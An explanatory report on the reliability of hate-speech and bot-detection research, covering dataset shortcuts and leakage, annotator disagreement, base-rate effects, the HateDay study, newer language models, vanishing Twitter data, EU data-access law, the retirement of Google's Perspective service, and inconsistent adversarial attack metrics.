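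The classifier had learned to associate sport with abuse. Many of the sexist tweets in the dataset were about women as football commentators, so the words most closely associated with abuse included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". Wiegand and colleagues ran the classifier on 500 random new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were. Removing just 25 topic words from the original dataset lowered the classifier's F1 score from 80.5% to 74.7%.

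Other datasets had similar flaws. In one, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts, so a classifier could learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse.

Wiegand and colleagues then tested each classifier on the other five datasets. The one trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored between 53% and 62%. But a classifier trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments scored 86% on Founta and colleagues' tweets, almost the same as the 87% for a classifier trained on those tweets. Both datasets started as random samples, with posts that were likely to be abusive added later. This suggests that random sampling helps, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because about three quarters of the abusive posts in both datasets contain an openly abusive word, which makes them easy to recognise anywhere.

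### A few authors, and test posts that leaked into training

The hateful tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset also come from very few users. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found that two users had written 65% of them. They calculated that a program that only recognised these two users' tweets would reach an F1 of 87% with no information about hate speech.

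Arango and colleagues checked two classifiers with reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on this dataset. They reproduced both scores but found that the teams that built the classifiers had accidentally let information from the test tweets into training. Badjatiya and colleagues had learned their word vectors from the whole dataset, including the labels of the test tweets. When Arango and colleagues learned the vectors from only the training tweets, macro F1 fell from 93% to 73%.

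Agrawal and Awekar had made extra copies of the hateful tweets, a common way to balance a dataset, but had done so before splitting the data. Suppose there are three copies of each hateful tweet, and each copy has an 85% chance of going into the training set. For any hateful tweet in the test set, the chance that training includes at least one of the other two copies is

1 − 0.15² ≈ 98%.

Hateful tweets were duplicated before the data was split, so nearly all the hateful tweets in the test set were also in the training set. (Arango and colleagues give a figure of 38%, but that is the share of all hateful tweets with copies in both sets.) Splitting the data before duplicating tweets reduced macro F1 from 94% to 80%.

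These corrected scores still came from tests in which tweets by the same authors appeared in both the training and test data. When Arango and colleagues put all of each author's tweets in one set or the other, macro F1 dropped to 44% for one classifier and 35% for the other. The classifiers did just as badly on HatEval, with an F1 of about 21% for hateful tweets.

The researchers tried to repair the dataset by allowing at most 250 tweets per author in each category and adding hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues. This raised the two classifiers' F1 for hateful tweets on HatEval to 53% and 62%, but a program that flagged every tweet would get 59%, because 42% of HatEval's tweets are hateful. Precision fell for both classifiers, and most of the gain came from flagging many more tweets. The experiment is good evidence that the original dataset was flawed, but the repaired one did not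 produce a useful classifier.

### One-question classifiers for bots

The most extreme shortcuts come from research on bots. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) tried very simple rules on well-known datasets of Twitter accounts. On Cresci and colleagues' 2017 dataset, a rule with one yes-or-no question classified 98% of accounts correctly, only two percentage points below the best neural network.

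In one dataset, genuine accounts could be identified by whether they had ever tweeted the word "earthquake". All of them had, because they came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter. On TwiBot-20, checking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five percentage points below the best model. TwiBot-20 had started from well-known accounts and automatically labelled verified ones as human.

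To check whether bots are really this easy to recognise everywhere, Hays and colleagues trained a more flexible kind of model on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans that the model gets right, so guessing scores 50%. When they left out TwiBot-20, the model scored 78% on the datasets it had trained on and 55% on TwiBot-20. Most of the other results were similar. The model did well on both of Cresci and colleagues' datasets (83% and 84%), but those two share some accounts.

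The model could use only a few basic facts that nearly all the datasets record, such as the number of followers, so a model with more information might have done somewhat better. Using every feature that each pair of datasets had in common gave similar results. The same method would work for text. If a trivial rule does well within a dataset and even a good model fails outside it, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

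### Bias and disagreement among annotators

Testing on a second dataset can't reveal a mistake that the annotators of both datasets made. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied tweets in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find offensive are ordinary. Classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label these tweets offensive as they were other tweets. The annotators were part of the cause. Annotators who were told which dialect a tweet was probably in were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

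Researchers still often skip this kind of check. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review of 56 studies from 2017 to 2025. Of these, 36% fully reported an analysis of bias or fairness. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to include one as earlier studies.

Shubeli and colleagues cite research suggesting that annotators of abusive language may disagree because they have legitimately different interpretations. On this view, the individual votes are information that a dataset should keep. Most dataset creators instead keep only the majority label, as if disagreement were only carelessness.

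A small calculation shows what a majority label can hide. Imagine a post that 60% of all possible annotators would call hateful. Three annotators picked at random will produce a "hateful" majority with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65.

If a majority vote of three annotators has a 65% chance of giving a post one label and a 35% chance of giving it the other, two teams of three will agree on the label only about 54% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). The label for such a post is close to random, so a classifier that disagrees with it may be no worse than one that agrees.

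A platform has to decide whether to keep or remove a post even when annotators disagree about it. One solution is to have annotators apply a detailed written rule instead of their own opinions. This reduces disagreement, but the labels are then correct only under that rule, and another platform may need different ones. A shared dataset can serve more people by publishing both the rule and the individual votes, because users can then compute the majority label themselves and also see the disagreement that it would hide.

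### Why rare hate means low precision

Even with perfect labels, a classifier's precision depends on how common hateful posts are. Let p be the share of posts that are hateful, TPR the true positive rate (another name for recall) and FPR the false positive rate. Then

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones. Here is how it does on 10,000 posts when half are hateful and when only 1% are.

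| | 50% hateful | 1% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 5,000 | 100 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 4,000 | 80 |
| Harmless posts | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 200 | 396 |
| Precision | 95% | 17% |
| F1 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The classifier's error rates on harmful and harmless posts are the same as before, but five out of six flags are now wrong. To get back to 95% precision, it would have to flag only four of the 9,900 harmless posts, cutting its false positive rate from 4% to 0.04%.

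*Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* lists English datasets in which the share of hateful posts ranges from 12% to 59%, so their F1 scores can't be compared directly with one another or with results on a real platform.

In practice the two rates change as well. Researchers who search for slurs collect many harmless posts that contain slurs, and these are easy to flag by mistake. Most posts on a real platform are about everyday topics such as food or the weather, so the false positive rate may be lower there. Only a test on a random sample of the platform's posts can show how the two effects balance out.

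### One day on Twitter

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) built such a sample, *HateDay*, from an archive of about 375 million tweets, practically everything posted on Twitter in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. After removing retweets, they randomly picked 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages. They picked another 20,000 from each of India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, where people tweet mainly in English, for a total of 240,000.

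Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following a detailed written rule. They had first practised on sets of 100 posts until they agreed well enough. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, though agreement was easier because so few were hateful.

The share of hateful tweets averaged 0.7% and ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language.

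Tonneau and colleagues then tested publicly available classifiers, two small language models (Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B), and Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service. They measured average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. The mean was 40% on existing academic datasets, 87.2% on HateCheck, a collection of functional tests, and 9.4% on HateDay.

Part of this fall happens because hateful tweets are rare. A program that gave tweets random scores would have an average precision about equal to the share of hateful tweets, which is 0.7% on HateDay. It would score much higher on HateCheck, where most of the texts are hateful. The 9.4% on HateDay is about 13 times the 0.7% expected from random scores, but it is still far too low for automatic removal. The best model did not reach 50% precision and 50% recall at the same time for any language or country.

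The mistakes also show real weaknesses in the classifiers. On average, 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Many high-scoring neutral tweets quoted someone else's hate speech, and others were replies that nobody could judge without seeing the conversation.

The hateful tweets that the models missed were often about politics. The annotators counted "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, and two thirds of the hateful tweets in German were political. Academic datasets contain much less political hate speech, and many definitions don't treat political supporters as a protected group. Some of these misses may therefore be another result of conflicting definitions of hate speech.

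The results for Nigeria also suggest that differences in definitions affect how well a classifier scores. Perspective scored 8.6% there, while a public classifier scored 30.9%. Tonneau and colleagues had based their labeling rule partly on the definition used for the public classifier.

The best model for each European language averaged 23.1%, compared with 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Perspective's score barely fell in French, from 40.1% on academic datasets to 37.7% on HateDay, but it dropped from 58.9% to 10.1% in English, the language with the most training data. Across the 12 samples, performance correlated strongly (0.76) with how closely the targets of hate in academic datasets matched those on Twitter, but not significantly with the amount of labelled data. A mismatch in targets is a plausible explanation for poor performance, but 12 samples are few, and the share of hateful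 tweets also affects the scores. India had both the largest share and the highest average precision (42.9%).

The researchers also asked how many tweets people would have to review if they started with the ones the best models scored highest. To find more than 80% of the hateful tweets, reviewers would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, which is 5.1 million a day for English. If they read only 1%, they would find between 20% and 40% of the hateful tweets in most languages and countries. For example, if 70 of 10,000 tweets were hateful, reviewers would read 100 tweets and find between 14 and 28 of the hateful ones. A model like this is useful for deciding what people should read first.

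HateDay covers one day on one platform. Some of its samples contain few hateful tweets (31 for Kenya), so the figures for individual countries are uncertain. Twitter may already have removed some hateful tweets, but probably not many, because the archive captured each tweet ten minutes after it appeared. The tests also left out the platforms' private classifiers, which can use information such as a user's history.

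### Have newer models solved the problem?

The models in the HateDay tests date from 2024 or earlier, and those in the studies by Wiegand and Arango are much older. Two studies from 2026 suggest that language models generalize better across datasets, though not reliably.

Both use AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random hateful post a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike precision and F1, AUC doesn't depend on how common hateful posts are, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms a platform would get.

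Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on one of three datasets (Davidson and colleagues' tweets, HatEval and HateXplain) and tested it on another. Its average AUC across the six pairs of training and test datasets was 0.672. Llama 3 8B, which they only asked whether each post was hateful, averaged 0.874.

Llama may have seen these public datasets during training. The researchers couldn't check that, so they repeated the test with OLMo-7B, a similar model whose training data is public. That data contained between a third and three fifths of the test texts. OLMo still reached 0.870 on a different dataset after they removed the texts that matched its training data, so memorization probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

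Even where Llama's confidence was high, however, its labels differed from the human labels on 7% of Davidson and colleagues' tweets, 24% of HatEval's and 35% of HateXplain's. In 99% of the HateXplain disagreements, Llama labelled a post hateful and the annotators did not. This consistency suggests that Llama applied a broader definition of hate speech, rather than making random errors.

Shubeli and colleagues also trained BERT further on Llama's labels and up to 2,000 human labels from the new dataset. When they picked the best method for each combination after the fact, their average AUC was 0.914, higher than Llama's. For HatEval, they had used a test set taken from the competition's training data. On the official test set, the one method they tried reached only 0.657 and 0.683, while Llama scored 0.763. Certain words and hashtags are linked to hate speech at different rates in the official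 training and test sets, so a classifier can fail to transfer even within a single dataset.

Girón and colleagues trained 12 models, most of them newer and larger than BERT, and tested them on five datasets. The table shows the AUC of some of these models on the dataset they trained on, followed by their average AUC on the other four.

| Model | Trained on Measuring Hate Speech | Trained on HateXplain |
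|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.869, then 0.742 | 0.866, then 0.688 |
| ModernBERT | 0.877, then 0.751 | 0.859, then 0.680 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.911, then 0.887 | 0.926, then 0.832 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.912, then 0.910 | 0.924, then 0.658 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.913, then 0.889 | 0.915, then 0.864 |

The larger models usually lose less performance on a different dataset, but they can still pick up the peculiarities of the one they were trained on. Mistral 24B transfers better than all the other models after training on Measuring Hate Speech, but worse than BERT after training on HateXplain.

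Girón and colleagues tested an alternative to ordinary training in which each language model answered ten questions about a text, such as whether it targets a protected group and whether the writer endorses the hateful words or only quotes them. A simple decision tree then used the answers to classify the text. Mistral 24B trained on HateXplain averaged 0.901 on the other datasets with this method and 0.658 with ordinary training. With Measuring Hate Speech as the training data, the method scored slightly lower than ordinary training (0.897 against 0.910). The method seems to help most when ordinary training on a dataset gives poor results on others.

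Girón and colleagues also measure robustness by dividing a model's AUC on other datasets by its AUC on the dataset it was trained on. This ratio can be misleading. DeBERTa, trained on HateXplain, scored 0.149 on that dataset, meaning that it mostly ranked posts in the wrong order, possibly because of swapped labels. It averaged 0.288 on the other datasets, so its ratio was 194%, which made it the most robust model by this measure.

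The two 2026 studies are also hard to compare with each other. Both asked an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to find the hateful posts in HateXplain without training it for the task. Shubeli and colleagues got an AUC of 0.877, and Girón and colleagues got 0.562, not much better than guessing. The teams used slightly different versions of Llama and different instructions, and Shubeli and colleagues had removed the offensive posts, which are the hardest to tell apart from hate speech.

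## What happens when the data and the reference classifiers disappear?

To repeat an old experiment, a researcher needs the same posts and the same classifier. Many tweets in well-known datasets are no longer online. On 31 December 2026, Google will also shut down Perspective, the toxicity-scoring service that researchers have long used as a common point of comparison.

### Datasets without text

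Twitter's terms barred researchers from publishing the tweets they had collected but allowed them to share each tweet's identification number (ID), so many released datasets contain only IDs and labels. To get the text, a researcher sends the IDs to Twitter's API, which programs use to request data, and receives whatever is still online, a process called rehydration. This gives users some control, because a tweet that its author deletes will also be missing from future copies of the dataset. But tweets that Twitter removed for breaking its rules will be missing too, and these are often the most important examples in a hate speech dataset.

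To measure the loss, Assenmacher, Sen and colleagues tried to rehydrate 12 English and German datasets of abusive language and 19 datasets of bot accounts in *The End of the Rehydration Era*. In the median abuse dataset, 69% of all tweets were still available, but only 54% of the harmful ones were. In the median bot dataset, 75% of all accounts and 64% of the bots were still available. The table shows some of the datasets described earlier, plus Midterm, a set of political accounts.

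| Dataset | Harmless tweets or human accounts still available | Harmful tweets or bots still available |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 64% | 50% |
| Founta and colleagues | 61% | 39% |
| Cresci 2015 | 83% | 23% |
| Cresci 2017 | 77% | 57% |
| TwiBot-20 | 95% | 90% |
| TwiBot-22 | 96% | 94% |
| Midterm | 87% | 0% |

Davidson and colleagues' tweets, OLID and HatEval don't have this problem because their creators shared the text itself.

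The uneven loss changes the class balance. Sexist and racist tweets originally made up 32% of Waseem and Hovy's dataset. If half of those and 64% of the others are still available, the share drops to 27%. That shift alone would have little effect on a classifier that catches 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones, lowering its precision from 90% to 88%.

Which hateful tweets are gone matters more than how many. If Twitter mostly removed blatant abuse, the remaining tweets are subtler, and a new classifier faces a harder test than the original paper's classifier did. Losses can also be very uneven when a few people wrote most of the posts. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, suspending two accounts could remove most of the hateful tweets.

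The evidence on how much missing posts distort results is mixed. One study of Twitter research in general, covering 30 datasets and more than 147 million tweets from 2012 to 2016, found that the text of the surviving tweets was largely representative of the originals. *Nonrandom tweet mortality and data access restrictions*, which is more relevant to research on abuse, found that sensitive datasets lose notably more posts than others, and that an attempt to replicate an influential study of violent tweets gave significantly different results.

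Missing tweets can also reappear. Assenmacher and colleagues tried to retrieve every ID twice, in early 2022 and again in March 2023. In the abuse datasets, 11,859 tweets disappeared between the two attempts and 5,343 reappeared, perhaps because Twitter had reinstated some banned accounts. Two teams that rehydrate the same list a year apart will therefore work with different posts, and each may have some that the other lacks. Assenmacher and colleagues recommend that researchers ask a dataset's creators for the original text before rehydrating it, and that they report exactly which IDs they retrieved. Of the 14 creators of abuse datasets they contacted, 11 replied within days and gave them access.

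When a tweet is missing, researchers can't alter it to create new adversarial examples. They also can't compare it with existing altered versions to check whether the original label still applies.

### What X charges

Before Elon Musk bought Twitter and renamed it X, academics could retrieve up to ten million tweets a month for free. X ended free academic access in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers widely used to study its platforms (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X's cheapest plan for retrieving tweets then cost $100 a month and allowed 10,000 tweets. Assenmacher and colleagues calculated that, at that rate, retrieving the tweets for all the abuse datasets in their review that came only as IDs would take 45 months and cost $4,500.

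Prices have since come down for small projects. X dropped its flat plans of $200 and $5,000 in April 2026 (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). In July, it listed prices of $0.005 per post and $0.01 per account. The same 450,000 tweets would now cost at most $2,250, and less in practice because X charges only for posts it returns. X caps these plans at three million posts a month, so one month would be enough to collect them.

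Larger projects are still out of reach for most researchers. The million accounts in TwiBot-22 would cost up to $10,000. An archive the size of the one behind HateDay would cost about $1.9 million, and downloading it under the monthly cap would take more than ten years. Researchers also can't buy posts that have been deleted.

### Access under EU law

The main legal route to platform data is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms and search engines with monthly users equal to at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, and in August 2026 it added Reddit to the list of platforms under the Act's stricter rules.

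Article 40(12) has required these platforms since 2023 to give eligible researchers access to data that is already public. Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that X approved no applications in the first five months and accepted only 4.7% in May 2024. Three part-time employees handled the requests. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researcher access.

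The decision also settled several disputes about what the rule means. Platforms may not reject researchers merely because they work outside a university or outside the EU. Access must be free, and a platform's terms may not forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data (collecting it automatically from the site's pages).

X agreed to change its practices, and the European Commission accepted its plan on 16 July 2026 (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an external audit. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had considered the plan insufficient, largely because of the audit arrangements. Musk is also trying to get the fine overturned, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government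 will join the case on his side.

Even researchers who get access may not get the posts they need. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe a test of Meta's and TikTok's research tools during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. They set up accounts, recorded every post that Instagram and TikTok recommended to them, and then looked for those posts in the research tools. Meta's tool excludes accounts with too few followers, which alone ruled out 49% of the Instagram posts. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, and the rate was roughly double for political content. The tools also left out much of the information about how the platforms had moderated posts.

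This is the same bias as in rehydrated datasets, since the posts that platforms remove are the most likely to be missing. Bekavac and Palmieri could measure it only because they had collected the posts independently, so the ruling on scraping is valuable. But X has promised only to stop forbidding scraping in its terms, and could still try to block scrapers technically.

Researchers may use the data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. Marsh and Seiling note that the Commission has not said how far this restricts what researchers produce from the data. This uncertainty affects public benchmarks, because anyone can download one and use it for something else, such as developing a commercial filter.

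Article 40(4) covers data that isn't public, which could in principle include removed posts or a platform's own records of what it flagged. Access to these would fill the most serious gap in existing datasets. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) set out the detailed rules in July 2025, and they took effect on 29 October, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

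They had approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which includes notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German social science institute GESIS. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, meet formal data security standards and apply separately for each platform. Such controls will probably make it hard for researchers to publish the posts they study, so Article 40(4) looks better suited to private audits of platforms than to open benchmarks.

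### Google's reference classifier

Perspective gives a short text a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for each of five related attributes, such as insult and threat. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the service, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that there is now less demand for a standalone tool like this. It stopped taking requests for new access in February 2026 and will not help users move to another service.

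In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied how much researchers had come to depend on Perspective. They searched three academic databases and followed citations, finding 241 papers that used or studied it. The first author sorted the papers by hand.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| One of the classifiers under test | 83 |
| Scoring the output of language models, or the prompts sent to them | 61 |
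| Measuring toxicity in social science research | 50 |
| Removing toxic text from training data | 29 |
| Critiques of the tool | 18 |

These counts are approximate. As a check, a language model sorted the same papers, and its categories matched the author's only 80% of the time, although the author changed just three labels on review. Still, in 140 of the 241 papers, researchers used Perspective as a measurement tool, so its mistakes became part of their findings.

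Perspective was easy to adopt because it was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. Once well-known benchmarks used it, other researchers had to use it to get comparable numbers. Hartmann and colleagues argue that it became the standard for these reasons, without anyone having shown that it was a valid measure.

Jigsaw defined a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. The instructions to annotators required only one of these conditions, so the model learned from labels that didn't match the published definition. Many researchers then used the toxicity score to measure something else, such as hate speech or political incivility. On tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold on the score gave an F1 above 0.33 against human labels for incivility.

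### Silent retraining

Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time without numbering the versions or publishing a list of changes. It had good reason to retrain the model, since slurs and coded language change, but researchers couldn't tell which version had produced a score or go back to an earlier one.

In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a large collection of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a language model will continue them with toxic text. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, although the text had not changed. The number labelled toxic fell by a net 49%, which implies a drop from roughly 20,000 to 10,000.

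The new scores also changed the ranking of the 37 language models in the toxicity test of HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. A developer could therefore gain or lose places without changing its model. Hartmann and colleagues don't say how far the models moved, so the rankings may have changed less than the labels did.

Model updates are a particular problem for attack research. Suppose a team scores "You are an idiot" in January and gets 0.83, then scores "You are an id1ot" in June and gets 0.41. If Jigsaw retrained the model in between, the team can't tell whether the spelling or the new version lowered the score. Scoring both texts on the same day mostly solves the problem within one study, but doesn't help with comparing that study to one from another year.

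### When one tool sets and marks the test

Hartmann and colleagues also argue that the use of Perspective has been circular. Developers have used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and researchers have used its scores as training labels for other systems. Many then used Perspective to grade the results.

Several studies have found that Perspective gives high toxicity scores to harmless posts in African American English. If a developer filters its training data with Perspective, it removes many of these posts, and its model learns less of the dialect. If the developer then uses Perspective to grade the model's output, the model scores as less toxic because it uses the dialect less, even though the filtering has made it a worse model.

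The mechanism is convincing, and each step in it has happened. But Hartmann and colleagues have not measured how much the full loop changed any particular model, and they call their evidence for it qualitative. Closed competitors may be no better than Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's flaws are unusually visible because Jigsaw published so much about it, including an early finding that the sentence "I am a gay man" got a high toxicity score.

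### What the stored scores can do

To preserve some record of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through it between 22 May and 28 August 2026. It returned scores for 5,897,618 of 6,162,826 texts (96%), and most of the texts it couldn't score were in languages it doesn't support. Civil Comments makes up almost a third of the collection, which also includes HateDay, HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech. Two of the 77 datasets duplicate others on the list, so the number of distinct texts is slightly lower.

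Researchers can still use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same posts, try different thresholds, or check whether Perspective flags harmless posts about one group more often than harmless posts about another. The collection also covers HateCheck's 3,728 functional tests, so Perspective's scores for those exact texts will remain available.

But the scores cannot be used to reproduce the results of older papers, because they come from whatever version or versions Jigsaw was running in mid-2026. Hartmann and colleagues could record only the time of each query. They also released IDs and scores without the texts, to respect the original datasets' licences and users' privacy. Readers therefore need the original dataset to see the text that was scored, and if that dataset contains only tweet IDs, the text may be gone.

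The saved scores cannot replace Perspective in adversarial testing. The collection may include a score for a seed, but after 31 December nobody can get one for a newly altered version of it. Researchers will be unable to run new attacks on Perspective or include it in a transfer attack with new examples. A model trained on the 5.9 million scores to imitate Perspective might match it closely on ordinary posts. But the scores contain little information about how Perspective reacts to unfamiliar disguises, so a successful attack on the imitation would be weak evidence about Perspective.

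### Ten requirements for a replacement

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a research field should own the instruments it depends on. They derive five technical and five governance requirements from Perspective's failures.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Problem with Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Reproducibility | A record of the model, data and metric behind each result, and a citable version of each release | Scores changed over time without explanation |
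| T2 Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying | Vague definitions let researchers use it for almost anything |
| T3 Contextuality | Input on who is speaking, who the target is and what came before | It confused replies to hate speech with hate speech |
| T4 Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far annotators agree | Scores reflected the model's confidence |
| T5 Multilinguality | Separate tests and results for every language | One abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi and its English equivalent 0.97 |
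| G1 Independence | Open-source code, no control by a single company, and separation from the systems under test | Google controlled it, and researchers used it both to label data and to grade models |
| G2 Transparency | Open model parameters, training data and annotation rules | Outsiders could measure its biases but not trace their causes |
| G3 Legitimacy | A definition worked out with affected communities, with their disagreements on record | Averaging hid disagreements |
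| G4 Accountability | Continuous independent audits, with published findings and fixes | Systematic errors went unnoticed |
| G5 Sustainability | Several funders, so that no single one can end the service | It closes because Google is leaving |

Seven of the ten requirements would make sense for almost any measuring tool. T4 and G3 assume that people disagree about the thing being measured, and T3 is specific to abusive language. The list comes from lessons learned from one tool, and nobody has yet built a replacement to test the list. Some requirements also conflict with privacy. Recording who is speaking to whom, or publishing annotators' backgrounds, means holding more personal data about people who may already be targets of abuse.

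None of the ten deals with altered texts, so a classifier could meet them all and still miss "id1ot". Publishing the model's parameters, as G2 requires, would also make white-box attacks possible. This is mostly an advantage for a research instrument, because anyone can test its weaknesses and repeat the test later. It would be a greater concern for a platform that used the same model to remove posts.

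### The available alternatives

Hartmann and colleagues judge that no existing classifier meets both T1 and T2. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers only seven languages and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

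OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories. Users call it by a name that always points to the latest model, so the model can change without notice, as Perspective's did. OpenAI had replaced its moderation model by the time researchers set out to replicate HateBench, the study that produced HateBenchSet.

Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma have downloadable parameters and take a written policy as part of their input. Researchers can therefore choose which definition of hate speech to apply, but the result depends on how they word it, and the wording often goes unrecorded. Different instructions may be one reason Shubeli's and Girón's teams got such different results from similar Llama models on HateXplain.

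That last criticism is easier to fix than the others. A team that saves the model file and publishes its full instructions and settings gives others nearly everything they need to repeat the measurement, whatever the company does next. The saved file can't meet the governance requirements, but it can still score new altered texts years later. Hartmann and colleagues themselves recommend open models with clear version numbers until something better exists, and human labels wherever possible.

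For the longer term, they point to Dynabench, a platform for building test sets. Meta started it, and MLCommons, a non-profit that maintains AI benchmarks, took it over in 2022. They similarly ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and annotation guidelines, and call on three academic associations to set up a permanent working group with its own funding. They don't estimate what a replacement would cost, and acknowledge that research grants usually run out long before a tool like this stops needing maintenance.

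## Why do attack success rates from different papers not compare?

Researchers who have the same posts and the same classifier can still publish very different success rates for the same attack. Some of the difference comes from papers dividing by different totals. The rest comes from what the researchers let the attacker do, which model they attack, where they set the threshold and which texts they start from.

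### One attack, four percentages

Suppose a test set contains N = 1,000 toxic posts. The classifier catches C = 800 of them. An attacker then alters those 800, and S = 600 get through. The attack success rate is the share of caught posts that the attack flips:

attack success rate = S / C = 600 / 800 = 75%.

Robust accuracy is the share of all posts that the classifier still judges correctly:

robust accuracy = (C − S) / N = 200 / 1,000 = 20%.

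Dividing the 600 successes by the 800 posts that the classifier originally flagged gives 75%, while dividing them by all 1,000 posts gives 60%. Counting every toxic post that ends up unflagged, including the 200 that the classifier missed from the start, gives 80%. A paper could report any of these figures as the "attack success rate" for the same attack.

The two standard measures are linked:

robust accuracy = accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

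If a paper gives the classifier's accuracy before the attack, a reader can convert between attack success rate and robust accuracy. This is harder when the test set also includes unaltered harmless posts, which can raise robust accuracy without making the attack less successful. Suppose a classifier has a robust accuracy of 20% on 1,000 toxic posts. If 9,000 harmless posts are added and the classifier clears 96% of them, robust accuracy rises to 88%, although just as many toxic posts get through as before.

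Toolkits can calculate attack success rates with different denominators. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for the free toolkit TextAttack, reports an attack on a classifier that judged 157 of 200 film reviews correctly. The attack flipped 128 of those. TextAttack skips texts that the classifier already gets wrong, so it reports a success rate of 128/157, or 81.5%, and a robust accuracy of 29/200, or 14.5%. OpenAttack's code, from a rival toolkit, divides successes by the number of texts the user supplies. If a user supplied all 200 reviews and only the same 128 attacks succeeded, the rate would be 64%.

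The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In *TextAttack*, which introduced the toolkit, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) trained an LSTM (an older kind of neural network) to classify film reviews, then trained a second version on adversarial examples to make it more robust. They attacked both with simulated typing errors. The success rates below are calculated from their accuracy figures.

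| Classifier | Accuracy before | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.3% | 59.0% | 24% |
| Training on adversarial examples | 61.9% | 52.6% | 15% |

The second classifier is more robust as measured by attack success rate, because it resists typing errors better. But its accuracy on unaltered texts has dropped so much that it classifies fewer texts correctly under attack, so its robust accuracy is lower.

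Papers on harmful content use other measures too. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the headline results of recent attack studies. The last column below converts these results into success rates where possible, assuming that the attackers did not alter text the classifier already misjudged.

| Content | Attacked classifier | Reported result | Implied success rate |
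|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | ALBERT | Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 13.1% | 86% |
| Misinformation | XLNet | Accuracy fell from 77.8% to 22.7% | 71% |
| Hate speech, spam | LSTM | Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 32.7% | 67% |
| Hate speech | LSTM | Accuracy after the attack was 0.7 of accuracy before | 30% |
| Misinformation | BERT | Success rate of 15.7% | 16% |
| Spam | GRU | F1 fell from 82% to 44% | Cannot be worked out |
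| Machine-generated text | RoBERTa | AUC fell from 99.6% to 51.1% | Cannot be worked out |

Putting the first five on one scale still doesn't show which attack is strongest, because the texts, the classifiers and the rules for the attacker all differ.

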